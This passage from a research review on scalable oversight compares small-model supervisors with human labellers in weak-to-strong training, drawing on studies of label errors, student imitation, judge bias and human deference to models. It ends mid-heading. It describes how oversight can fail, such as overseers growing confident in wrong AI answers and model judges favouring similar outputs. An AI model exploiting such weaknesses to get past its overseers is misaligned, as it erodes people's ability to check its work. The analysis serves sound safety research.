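| Supervisor's internal confidence | 25.6 | 26.7 | 27.3 |

The methods rank in the same order with the two smaller supervisors. With the largest, internal confidence moves from last place to second, and Kendall's tau with the earlier order is only 0.33. The trust function wins with all three supervisors, so regret is still zero and the winner looks more stable than the order below it. Most of the gaps are half a point or less, so the change in order could be noise. The largest supervisor is also as large as its student, so it is hardly a weak one.

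The filter that performed best cannot be used with human supervisors. A trust function is a small network that estimates whether the supervisor's answer is right from the supervisor's internal activations as it answers. Internal confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. A human labeller provides neither activations nor such a probability. Of the three filters, only stated confidence could be used directly with people, and it did slightly worse than random selection with all three supervisors.

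Changing the student can matter as much as changing the supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the same 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 supervisor with students of different sizes on general-knowledge questions. Choosing labels with an outside reward model was the worst of six approaches for the 7-billion-parameter student, half a point below random selection. For the 13-billion-parameter student, it was second best, 3.7 points above random.

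The methods that Anthropic's Claude agents discovered show similar variation. Wen and colleagues took two that had worked on chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and code. The best one helped on both, while the other helped on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers explained that the second method relied heavily on the answers the student gives before any training, which were much worse on code. An explanation like this is more useful than a count of wins for predicting what will happen with people, because researchers can check a new supervisor or task for the same problem.

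### Equal accuracy, unequal students

A model that gets about as many answers right as a person would may still be a poor proxy for that person. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, at least for a simplified kind of student.

Their student can represent some patterns and not others. When it trains on weak labels, it inherits the part of the supervisor's error that fits the patterns it can represent, and it filters out the rest. In the simplest case, measured in squared error,

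student's error = error it would make even with correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error.

Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 10, of which the student inherits 1, and another has a squared error of 4, all of which the student inherits. The second supervisor is much more accurate, but the first trains the better student.

Li and Cai give an example in which two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. They also simulated a group of supervisors and ranked them by accuracy and by how good a student each produced. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors pointed evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure.

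Researchers cannot determine which supervisor is better for a student from unlabelled data alone, however much they have. Li and Cai construct two situations where each supervisor gives the same answers but the correct answers differ. A student trained by the first supervisor ends up worse than that supervisor in one situation and better in the other, and a researcher without the correct answers could not tell the two situations apart.

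Having some correct labels does resolve the question. Deciding how much weight to give each of several supervisors takes more correct labels as the number of supervisors grows, but not as the student becomes more complex. EleutherAI similarly concluded from its experiments that, because results varied so much between tasks and model sizes, developers supervising a superhuman model would need a "validation set" whose answers are more reliable than ordinary human labels.

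The proofs apply to linear students and squared error, and all the experiments use synthetic data. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy misleads in practice.

### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues directly tested how the type of error affects the student. They used a mid-sized model to turn each question in SciQ, a set of science questions, into a list of numerical features. The supervisor was a simple classifier that could use only some of those features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce anything the supervisor did.

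They then trained students on three kinds of labels.

1. **Fully imitable errors.** The labels came straight from the supervisor. The student hardly improved on it, and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right, which means that it was copying mistakes.
2. **Random errors.** The researchers started from correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels, because random flips have no pattern to learn and largely cancel out.
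3. **A mixture.** They added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student got back to roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

A second experiment used full language models and six sets of labels with identical accuracy. One set had the small model's real mistakes. In the others, the wrong labels were on random questions, the longest questions, the shortest questions, those the ceiling model was least sure about, or those it answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between the sets. The student began copying errors on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, much sooner than it copied a small model's real mistakes.

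The confidence loss is meant to stop this copying. In its simplest form, it trains the student toward a blend of two answers:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" (1), the supervisor's label is 0.3, and α is 0.5. If the student leans toward "yes", the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, which correctly favors "yes". If the student has already learned the supervisor's mistake and leans toward "no", the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15, which is further from the truth than the original label. The method therefore helps when the student draws on its own knowledge before it learns the supervisor's errors, and it can reinforce those errors when the student learns them first.

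Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which imitating the weak supervisor was trivial. They added a sentence to every question giving the weak supervisor's answer, so the student could match the labels perfectly just by reading that sentence.

| | PGR with plain finetuning | PGR with the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| Supervisor's answer included in the question | 0.002 | 0.046 |

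The confidence loss still performed better on average, but its advantage fell from about 0.6 to 0.044, with a lot of variation between tasks. Because the order of the two methods did not change, a researcher who measured only ranking agreement would have counted this as a success for the proxy.

The order can also change with other pairs of methods. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. Method A trains the student to rely more on its own answers. The student then keeps 10% of the errors that are hard to imitate and 90% of those that are easy to imitate. Method B spends the same budget on checking labels, which removes half of each kind of error. For simplicity, the student makes no other mistakes, and the strong ceiling is 100%.

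| Share of errors that are easy to imitate | Errors left by A | Errors left by B | PGR with A | PGR with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 | 150 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 150 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 222 | 150 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The labels are 70% accurate in every row. If small models resemble the first row and human supervisors resemble the last, a researcher who relies on the proxy will choose A, which leaves 72 more wrong answers per thousand than B.

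Some evidence suggests that small models make errors that are unusually hard to copy. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though all were trained to imitate its labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models. Human errors are probably easier to copy, a concern they called imitation saliency.

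If this mechanism is right, proxy results should be too optimistic, especially for methods like the confidence loss that depend on the student disagreeing with its labels. They should also rank some methods in the wrong order, because methods that improve the labels themselves should lose less of their benefit with human supervisors. Human inconsistency partly offsets this effect. People misread questions, get tired and click the wrong button, and AlpacaFarm, which simulates human feedback, found that such variability affects the outcome of training. If most human errors were random in this way, students would filter out many of them, and proxy results could even be too pessimistic.

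### What the supervisor knows and the student does not

Burns and colleagues explained their results as elicitation, meaning that the student already has the knowledge and the weak labels only bring it out. A supervisor may also know things that the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much such knowledge contributes in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

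They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. Counting how often the models agree is misleading, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions whatever their weaknesses. If two unrelated models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% by chance. The measure, called CAPA, subtracts this expected agreement:

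similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near guess.

Goel and colleagues paired four weak supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks using the confidence loss. The more similar the supervisor and student were before training, the less the student gained (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. When the researchers controlled for that difference, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

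Goel and colleagues also sorted the test questions by which models answered them correctly. On questions that the weak supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time. Only elicitation can explain those successes. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

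A student could therefore score above the usual ceiling. On average, the untrained student scored 75.1%. Compared with that, the weak supervisor scored 4.1 points higher, the trained student 7.4 points higher, and the ceiling model 11.2 points higher. A student that combined everything the supervisor and the ceiling model got right would score 14.1 points higher than the untrained student. PGR calculated from these averages is 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with this higher one.

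The study cannot establish that similarity between models causes smaller gains, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing what it can do. It also tested only one training method, so it shows that gains depend on the supervisor, but not that the ranking of methods does.

A method that always sides with the student can help one supervisor and harm another, depending on how often each supervisor is right when the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 questions with two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right each time. If the supervisor is a small model that is right on 4 of the questions, the method corrects 16 labels and spoils 4, a net gain of 12. If the supervisor is a person who is right on 12, the same method corrects 8 labels and spoils 12, a net loss of 4. A method that leaves the labels alone has no effect in either case.

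People's knowledge may overlap less with a strong model's than a small model's does, but this needs to be tested and probably varies by subject. A small model has usually learned from much the same kind of text as its student, so it knows few facts that the student lacks, whereas a nurse or a native speaker of a rare language may know many. Where people do know more that the student lacks, proxy results are likely to underestimate how much the student can gain and overrate methods that let it overrule the supervisor's labels.

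That advantage may not last, because a person could add less as models learn more. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models and looked only at pairs from different developers, so shared training at one company does not explain the trend. If the proxies improve, their errors may come to resemble the student's even more closely, which would make them worse substitutes for people in this respect.

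The same mechanism appears in an experiment with human judges. In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model scored higher on exam questions than either the people or the model did alone, which looked like successful oversight. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes the conversations and finds that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, both in the original data and in a replication. This suggests that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy would beat both the person and the model without anyone detecting an error, and it would stop working once the model knew everything the person did.

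Longer conversations may have happened on harder questions, so the pattern is only suggestive. It also doesn't explain the results on the story questions, where people and the model may have contributed different skills.

Similarity causes a different problem when the proxy is a judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged a small model from its own family to be right 71% of the time and the more capable Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, which has known answers, the order was reversed, with the small model scoring 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, scores were higher for models that made mistakes like the judge's own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The effect was strongest among the smaller judges, the kind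 most likely to stand in for people. In an oversight experiment, this bias would favor whichever method produces answers that resemble the proxy's own. It should therefore cause the proxy to rank methods in the wrong order, without making results generally too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Supervisors who react to what they read

The small supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments produce fixed labels without seeing the student's answers. People who supervise an AI system will often see its answer first, and that can change how they look for evidence.

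*Confirmation bias* tested this with people in two experiments. Participants answered two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with very few speakers. The researchers chose these subjects so that participants would know little that the model didn't. In both experiments the model was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, discussing each one with GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer. Half of them first read two arguments written by a language model, one for each option. Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better to accept its initial answer every time.

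Reading both arguments did not significantly improve final accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. It did make people move less toward the model's answer, and in an exploratory analysis they were more often right when the model was wrong. But their stated probabilities were less accurate, since deferring to a model that is right three times out of four is usually a good strategy.

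The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. In it, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had generated to help them check its answer.

The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In the first wave of participants, the group with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. The second wave showed no significant difference. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful, so the experiment tested a weak version of the method.

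More worryingly, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching the web, even when the answer was wrong. This still happened in the second wave, when participants were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The authors suggest that participants treated any support for a detail in the explanation as support for its conclusion.

Confirmation bias is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Misleading web pages could also have pushed people toward wrong answers. A comparison group of ten people did the same research without AI help and scored 73%, about the same as everyone else. If seeing GPT-4's answer had badly distorted people's judgment, we might expect this group to have done better, though the answer could also have helped on some questions and hurt on others. Ten people are too few to settle the question. The group's two best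 members scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

The authors also caution that their null results apply only to the simple procedures they tested and ["say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly"]. The increase in confidence still matters for proxies because a static labeller can't become more confident in this way.

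A model acting as a judge is closer to the human case because it reads what the stronger model writes. The authors cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models too. They also compare their first experiment with a study by Kenton and colleagues, in which weak models judged debates about an answer that a stronger model had chosen. Hearing both sides gave those model judges no consistent advantage overall, but it helped when the stronger model was wrong, and the human participants showed the same pattern. The results matched only partly, because debate also made the model judges less accurate when the stronger model was right, while people showed no such loss.

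Even when a person's approach works for a model, it may work for a different reason. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations and told it to question itself in the same style on 72 new questions. For most participants, this had little effect on the model's accuracy. The best result came from a participant whose conversations were unusually long, which raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers think these conversations helped because they gave the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer, much like asking it to reason aloud, and not because the participant had found an especially good way to check claims.

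A static proxy will overestimate how much a method helps people if the method shows them the model's answer before they judge it, because the answer can sway people but not the proxy. It will underestimate a method designed to stop people from deferring to the model, as the paired arguments were, because the proxy doesn't defer in the first place. A researcher who used the proxy to choose between the two methods would be biased toward the wrong one.

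## Experiments in which people supply the weak labels

The most direct way to test small-model labellers as proxies would be to run the same weak-to-strong experiment with human labellers as well:

1. Non-experts label a set of questions. The researchers know the correct answers, but the labellers don't.
2. A small model that gets the same share of the questions right labels the same set.
3. The researchers train copies of a much stronger model on each set of labels, using plain finetuning and several methods meant to improve on it.
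4. They rank the methods by the accuracy of the resulting students, once for each kind of labeller, and compare the two orders.

Searches of a large preprint archive up to December 2026 found no study that had done all of this. The searches did not cover the rest of the web, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to these experiments. Labellers never see the student model, so researchers could collect the human labels once and reuse them for every method. Human judges, by contrast, have to take part again whenever the procedure changes.

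Matching the two labellers on accuracy would rule out the simplest explanation for any difference, that one was more accurate. But equally accurate supervisors can still train students that perform differently. Li and Cai prove that, for their simplified students, this remains true even if the researcher also knows how far the supervisors' errors overlap. Comparing the labels therefore cannot replace training the students.

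Several studies come close to this test, but each lacks at least one part of it.

### Weak models as replacements for labellers

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, compared human labels with a weak model's labels for training the same student models. They used about 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful and harmless answer. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on the human choices in one part of the data, then used it to label the rest. They trained students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on the rest, using either the weak model's labels or the original human ones. A separate reward model then scored the answers the students generated.

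The 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 4.84 with the weak model's labels and 4.63 with human labels. Over five further random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67. Given the variances Tao and Li report, the standard error of the 0.14 difference is about 0.23, so the two kinds of labels did about equally well. A larger student, Mistral-7B, scored 7.90 with the weak model's labels and 7.19 with human ones.

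The students did similarly well even though the weak model's choice matched the human choice on only 60.6% of pairs. To test whether wrong labels simply do little harm, Tao and Li randomly reversed 39.4% of the human labels, which gave the same rate of agreement. The student's score fell to 3.91. The weak model's labels did less damage because they mostly differed from the human labels on pairs whose two responses were similar in quality. Where the labels differed, the reward model scored the weak model's choice higher 44.3% of the time.

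The study also includes a very small test of ranking agreement. Tao and Li trained students with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. They did this with and without first finetuning the students on the preferred answers.

| Training method | Score with weak-model labels | Score with human labels |
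|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 3.83 | 3.77 |
| Finetuning on preferred answers, then DPO | 4.84 | 4.63 |

The first stage added 1.01 points with the weak model's labels and 0.86 with human labels, so the effect had the same direction and a similar size. The direction would match half the time by chance, however, and finetuning on good answers first is standard practice that most researchers would expect to help. Tao and Li also varied how strongly training holds the student to its starting point. With both kinds of labels, scores were high at the weaker settings and declined at the stronger ones.

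Other features of the design make this a lenient test of a proxy. The weak model learned its preferences from the same crowdworkers it was compared with, whereas in most weak-to-strong experiments the small model learns from correct answers. The task also had no correct answers, so the experiment had no true strong ceiling and could not match the labellers on accuracy. A reward model and GPT-4 did all the scoring.

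Burns and colleagues found that weak labels worked much less well on ChatGPT preference data, where they measured how well the student predicted human preferences. Tao and Li argue that this measure is questionable because human preferences are noisy, and that researchers should instead assess the answers a student writes. Departing from the crowdworkers' mistakes can raise a student's score on its answers, even though it lowers its score on predicting preferences.

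Tao and Li wanted to know whether a weak model could replace human labellers. It can if students trained on its labels do at least as well as students trained on human labels. Predicting results with human labellers is a different test, because the weak model's labels must then lead to the same results as human labels, including bad results where people label badly. Mistral-7B scored 0.71 points higher with the weak model's labels than with human labels, which supports replacing people but means that the weak-label score overestimates the human-label score.

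### Training without the human labels

The two questions diverge further on tasks that people do poorly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a method that discards outside labels altogether. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label the data itself and then trains the model on those labels. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

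score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently infer each label from all the others. Contradictions are logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and the penalty for contradictions. Without that penalty, the search could score well by giving every item the same label. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

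One of their tasks was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time on test items, and 53.8% of the time on the 48 examples used to prompt the model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 80.5% when trained on correct labels and 79.7% with ICM. Its accuracy was much lower when it was prompted with the human labels. This is close to the situation oversight researchers worry about, because the model has an ability its human supervisors lack and their labels fail to bring it out.

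Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained on labels from GPT-4o, a capable commercial chatbot rather than a small model. On a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the Llama model was 65.2% accurate with GPT-4o's labels and 65.5% with human labels, so GPT-4o would have predicted the human result very well. On the blog posts, GPT-4o's labels gave 77.0% accuracy, much better than people could do, so it would have been a poor predictor. A model's value as a proxy for people can therefore depend on whether people can do the task.

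ICM, which ignores the supervisor's labels, scored 68.0% on the chatbot comparisons. On both these and the blog posts, it did better than training on the labels from either kind of supervisor. A researcher who had used GPT-4o as a proxy would therefore have chosen the better method both times, but would have greatly underestimated its benefit on the blog posts.

That order depends on the model already knowing what the labels are meant to convey. To show this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A person with that taste could have labelled the pairs perfectly, but a small model that did not know the person's taste would do no better than ICM. A proxy experiment could therefore find that the supervisor's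 labels add nothing, even though a human supervisor's labels would supply the only useful information.

The researchers also tried the method at a commercial scale. They trained one reward model on ICM labels and another on the human labels Anthropic uses in production, then used each to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality. These results are relevant to replacing human labels, but the experiment had no weak-model condition, so it cannot show whether such a condition would have predicted them.

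### Easy questions and weak chess players

Another approach is to collect labels only where people are reliable. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues trained models on easy items with human labels and tested them on hard ones, where the models often did well. The supervisors are people, and the student has to generalize beyond the items they labelled. But the labels are mostly correct, so the study doesn't test whether the student copies human mistakes. It also doesn't rank methods under two kinds of labeller.

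Proxy experiments may unintentionally produce a similar effect. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their filter for weak labels tended to keep easier examples, which partly explains why it helped. But those examples are easy for a small model, and people may find different ones easy. For example, a small model may reliably recall an obscure date but miscount the words in a sentence. If a method works by favoring easy examples, researchers would need to check that it still picks out reliable labels when people supply them.

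In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on the games of weak human players. These supervisors made many mistakes, but the model could outplay them. To see how this is possible, suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the remaining 60% are spread over ten other moves. A model that always picks the most common move will play the best one. But if half of the players make the same mistake, the model will make it too.

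The result shows that a student can surpass human supervisors when their mistakes are scattered enough. It doesn't show how human supervisors compare with model supervisors, because no student was trained on games from a weak chess program of equal strength. Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles labelled by models, but the two studies' tasks and training methods were too different for their results to be compared.

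### Do methods keep their order when the errors are human?

The closest precedent for comparing rankings comes from image classification. For years, researchers there tested methods for handling wrong labels by randomly changing some correct labels. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected real human mistakes and ran many of the same methods on both kinds of error.

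They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. Through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, 747 workers labelled its 50,000 training images, with three workers per image. Base pay came to about $450 for all 150,000 labels. The researchers blocked people who submitted obviously patterned answers, but did not screen anyone for accuracy. They made five sets of labels from the results:

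- three sets with one worker's label per image, of which 17% to 18% were wrong;
- a majority vote, with 9% wrong;
- a "worst" set, which used a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had given one, with 40% wrong.

For each set they made a synthetic counterpart. They counted how often people mistook each class for each other class, then changed correct labels at random at the same rates. If workers labeled 25% of trucks as automobiles, the synthetic set also had 25% of trucks labeled as automobiles, but these were chosen at random instead of being the ones that looked most like cars. The two sets therefore had the same accuracy and the same confusions between classes, and differed only in which images were mislabeled.

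That difference had a large effect. In the first single-worker set, 82.8% of the labels were right. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 92.9% on test images when its training labels were correct, 91.0% when they had synthetic errors and 85.0% when they had human errors. If the labels are treated as the weak supervisor, the performance gap recovered is 0.81 with synthetic errors and 0.22 with human errors. These two values are approximate, because label accuracy was measured on the training images and network accuracy on test images.

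This is probably because people make mistakes on ambiguous images, so their errors follow a pattern that a network can learn. Wei and colleagues divided the images in each class into groups of similar pictures and found that human error rates varied significantly between groups. They also found that networks memorized wrong labels more readily when people had made the errors.

They published accuracies for 18 methods, including ordinary training, on both kinds of labels. The table shows eight of these methods on the "worst" set. Gains are in percentage points over ordinary training, and ranks are among all 18 methods.

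| Method | Gain with synthetic errors | Gain with human errors | Rank, synthetic | Rank, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | +6.9 | +14.9 | 1 | 1 |
| ELR+ | +0.7 | +13.4 | 2 | 2 |
| GCE | +0.4 | +3.0 | 3 | 13 |
| Forward correction | +0.2 | +2.1 | 5 | 16 |
| Backward correction | +0.1 | −0.1 | 6 | 18 |
| CAL | −0.9 | +7.7 | 12 (tied) | 3 |
| CORES² | −1.4 | +5.9 | 15 | 5 |
| ELR | −4.8 | +5.9 | 18 | 6 |

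Across all 18 methods, Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.00 on this set. On the other four CIFAR-10 sets it ranges from 0.09 to 0.38. With 18 methods, rho has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of the five sets shows a clear relationship. But all five use the same workers' labels, so they are far from independent tests.

Sign agreement on the "worst" set is also poor. Of the 17 alternatives to ordinary training, 16 helped with human errors but only 7 helped with synthetic ones, and the two effects had the same sign for 6. A researcher relying on synthetic errors would have concluded that most of these methods were useless or harmful.

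DivideMix nevertheless came first and ELR+ second in all five comparisons, so a researcher who wanted only the best method would have chosen correctly from the synthetic results. ELR+'s second place on the synthetic version of the "worst" set was uncertain, because it led GCE by only 0.3 points and its results varied by several points between runs. DivideMix and ELR+ both use two networks and more elaborate training than most of the others. Without them, rho for the remaining 16 methods falls to between −0.43 and 0.12. Someone using the synthetic "worst" set to choose from those 16 would have picked GCE, which reached 80.7% with human errors. CAL reached 85.4%, so the regret would have been 4.7 points.

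Some of the changes in rank are noise, because most methods scored within about a point of one another on the single-worker sets with synthetic errors. The reversal between GCE and CAL is much too large to be noise, since their results varied by less than half a point between runs.

The ranking plausibly changed because Wei and colleagues generated synthetic errors that depended only on the class, which favored methods designed for such errors. The forward and backward corrections estimate how often each class is mistaken for another and adjust the training to compensate, which works if mistakes depend only on the class. CAL and CORES² were designed for mistakes that depend on the individual image, and they rose in the ranking when the errors were human.

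Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One worker labelled each image, and 40% of the labels were wrong. Rho between the human and synthetic rankings was 0.92, or 0.89 without the top two methods. The same 18 methods and the same way of generating errors gave a close match on CIFAR-100 but almost none on CIFAR-10. Someone who had checked synthetic errors against human ones only on CIFAR-100 would have had good reason to trust the synthetic errors, and would have been misled on CIFAR-10.

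The researchers don't explain the contrast in rankings, but one possible reason is that the human errors were more like the synthetic ones. For about half of the 100 classes, they found no significant evidence that human errors depended on the individual image. But each class had only 500 training images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, which makes such a dependence harder to detect.

This experiment still differs from the direct test in two ways. First, the synthetic errors were random changes rather than a small model's mistakes. A small model's errors would also depend on the individual image and might resemble human errors more closely, so the rankings could agree better. Second, the students were ordinary image networks trained from scratch, without the broad knowledge that lets a large pretrained model override its supervisor. The experiment does show that matching both accuracy and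 the confusions between classes is not enough to preserve the ranking of methods.

Random errors can make training look either easier or harder than it is with the errors that people or models make. On CIFAR-10, networks usually did better with random errors than with human ones. But Tao and Li found that a weak model's labels led to better results than equally accurate labels with random errors, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues found the same for labels produced by ICM. The results probably differ because of which items are mislabeled. Tao and Li's weak model mostly departed from the human choice when the two answers were about equally good, while random changes also reversed the clear cases. An error on a nearly tied pair teaches the student little that is wrong, but a confident human mistake about an ambiguous photograph can teach it a false rule.

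### Recent methods tested only with models

Many newer weak-to-strong methods have used only model supervisors. These include the methods that Anthropic's Claude agents discovered and the trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues. Some could be run on human labels with little change, but others need information that people don't provide.

*EnsemW2S* (2025) belongs to the second group. It combines several weak models at the level of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. To do the same with people, researchers would need each person's probabilities for every next token. The paper calls the weak models' training data "human-level", but this term describes the difficulty of the examples and does not mean that people acted as supervisors.

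RAVEN, the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), should transfer more easily to human supervisors. It is designed for weak models trained on data unlike the data they must label. The student first trains only on examples where all the weak models agree, and then learns how much weight to give each model. It typically gave the most weight to the best model without being told which one that was. Several human labellers could take the models' place, but the paper uses weak models to simulate them.

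Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) also rely on agreement in *DC-W2S*. They wanted to train a model to check individual steps of reasoning about biology, such as whether switching off one gene affects another. Expert labels would have been too expensive, so they generated 351,000 chains of reasoning and had models label every step. For some labels, a model judged the step directly. For others, models continued the reasoning from that step, and the researchers counted how often they reached the correct final answer. A majority vote settled each label.

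The method then measures how far to trust each label in two ways:

agreement on a step = 1 − variance of its labels

neighborhood agreement = average agreement on the 20 most similar steps.

If four labellers all mark a step as correct, the variance is 0 and agreement is 1. If they split evenly, the variance is 0.25 and agreement is 0.75. Neither formula requires the labellers to be models, so a team with several human labels per step could use both. The team would have to allow for the advantage the model labellers had from access to the correct final answer.

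Choosing labels on which supervisors agree is one of the few recent ideas that researchers could test directly with people, and its results with models are mixed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared training on randomly chosen weak labels with training on labels where two weak models agreed. With a small OLMo2 supervisor, choosing by agreement raised a 13-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 74.7% to 76.7%. With a small Qwen3 supervisor, it lowered an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 83.8% to 82.9%.

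How well majority voting works with people depends on how often they make the same mistake. On CIFAR-10, a majority vote of three workers halved the share of wrong labels, from about 18% to 9%. Voting helped less when Wei and colleagues piloted the same procedure on CIFAR-100, where many workers lacked the background knowledge to tell similar animals and trees apart.

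## Training methods compared with simulated and with real human feedback

Tao and Li compared two training recipes using both human and model labels. A year earlier, in *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had compared several methods. They trained chatbots with each method on simulated human feedback, repeated the training with feedback from real people, and checked whether the methods ranked in the same order. Their models are now very old, but the design is still unusual because they did both the training and the scoring twice.

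### The same methods, trained twice

All the methods started from the same chatbot, called SFT 10k. Dubois and colleagues made it by finetuning LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. SFT 10k then generated two answers to each of 10,000 other instructions. Simulated annotators and crowdworkers separately picked the better answer in each pair.

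The researchers ran four methods on both sets of choices:

- **PPO** is ordinary RLHF: the chatbot learns to raise its score from a reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point.
- **Best-of-1024** leaves the chatbot as it is. For each instruction, the chatbot writes 1,024 answers and returns the one with the highest reward.
- **Expert iteration** finetunes the chatbot on answers selected in that way, so that it only has to write one.
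- **Binary FeedME** has no reward model. It finetunes the chatbot on the preferred answer in each pair.

Annotators scored each chatbot by comparing its answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. A chatbot's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won. Simulated annotators scored the chatbots trained on simulated choices, and crowdworkers scored the ones trained on human choices.

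The 16 crowdworkers came from a pool of 34 and had each agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test questions. Collecting their choices for training cost $3,000 and scoring each chatbot cost another $242, while a thousand simulated choices cost $6.

Each of the 13 simulated annotators combined a model with a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four ChatGPT and four Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two included instructions to prefer long or short answers. For training, the researchers also reversed 25% of the choices at random to imitate real annotators' inconsistency. They left this noise out of the scoring because it would not change the chatbots' ranking.

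Ten systems have both a simulated and a human win rate.

| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 | Outside model |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 | Outside model |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | Learns from feedback |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 | Learns from feedback |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 | Learns from feedback |
| SFT 52k | 39.2 | 40.7 | Example answers only |
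| SFT 10k (starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 | Example answers only |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 | Learns from feedback |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 | Outside model |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 | Outside model |

The two rankings differ in only two places. People put PPO above ChatGPT and SFT 10k above SFT 52k, and the simulated annotators reversed both pairs. Four systems therefore differ by one rank each, so Spearman's rho is 1 − (6 × 4)/990 = 0.98. Dubois and colleagues also report a rho of 0.94 without the outside models. Six systems remain, two of which differ by one rank each, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/210 = 0.94.

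### Four methods behind a correlation of 0.98

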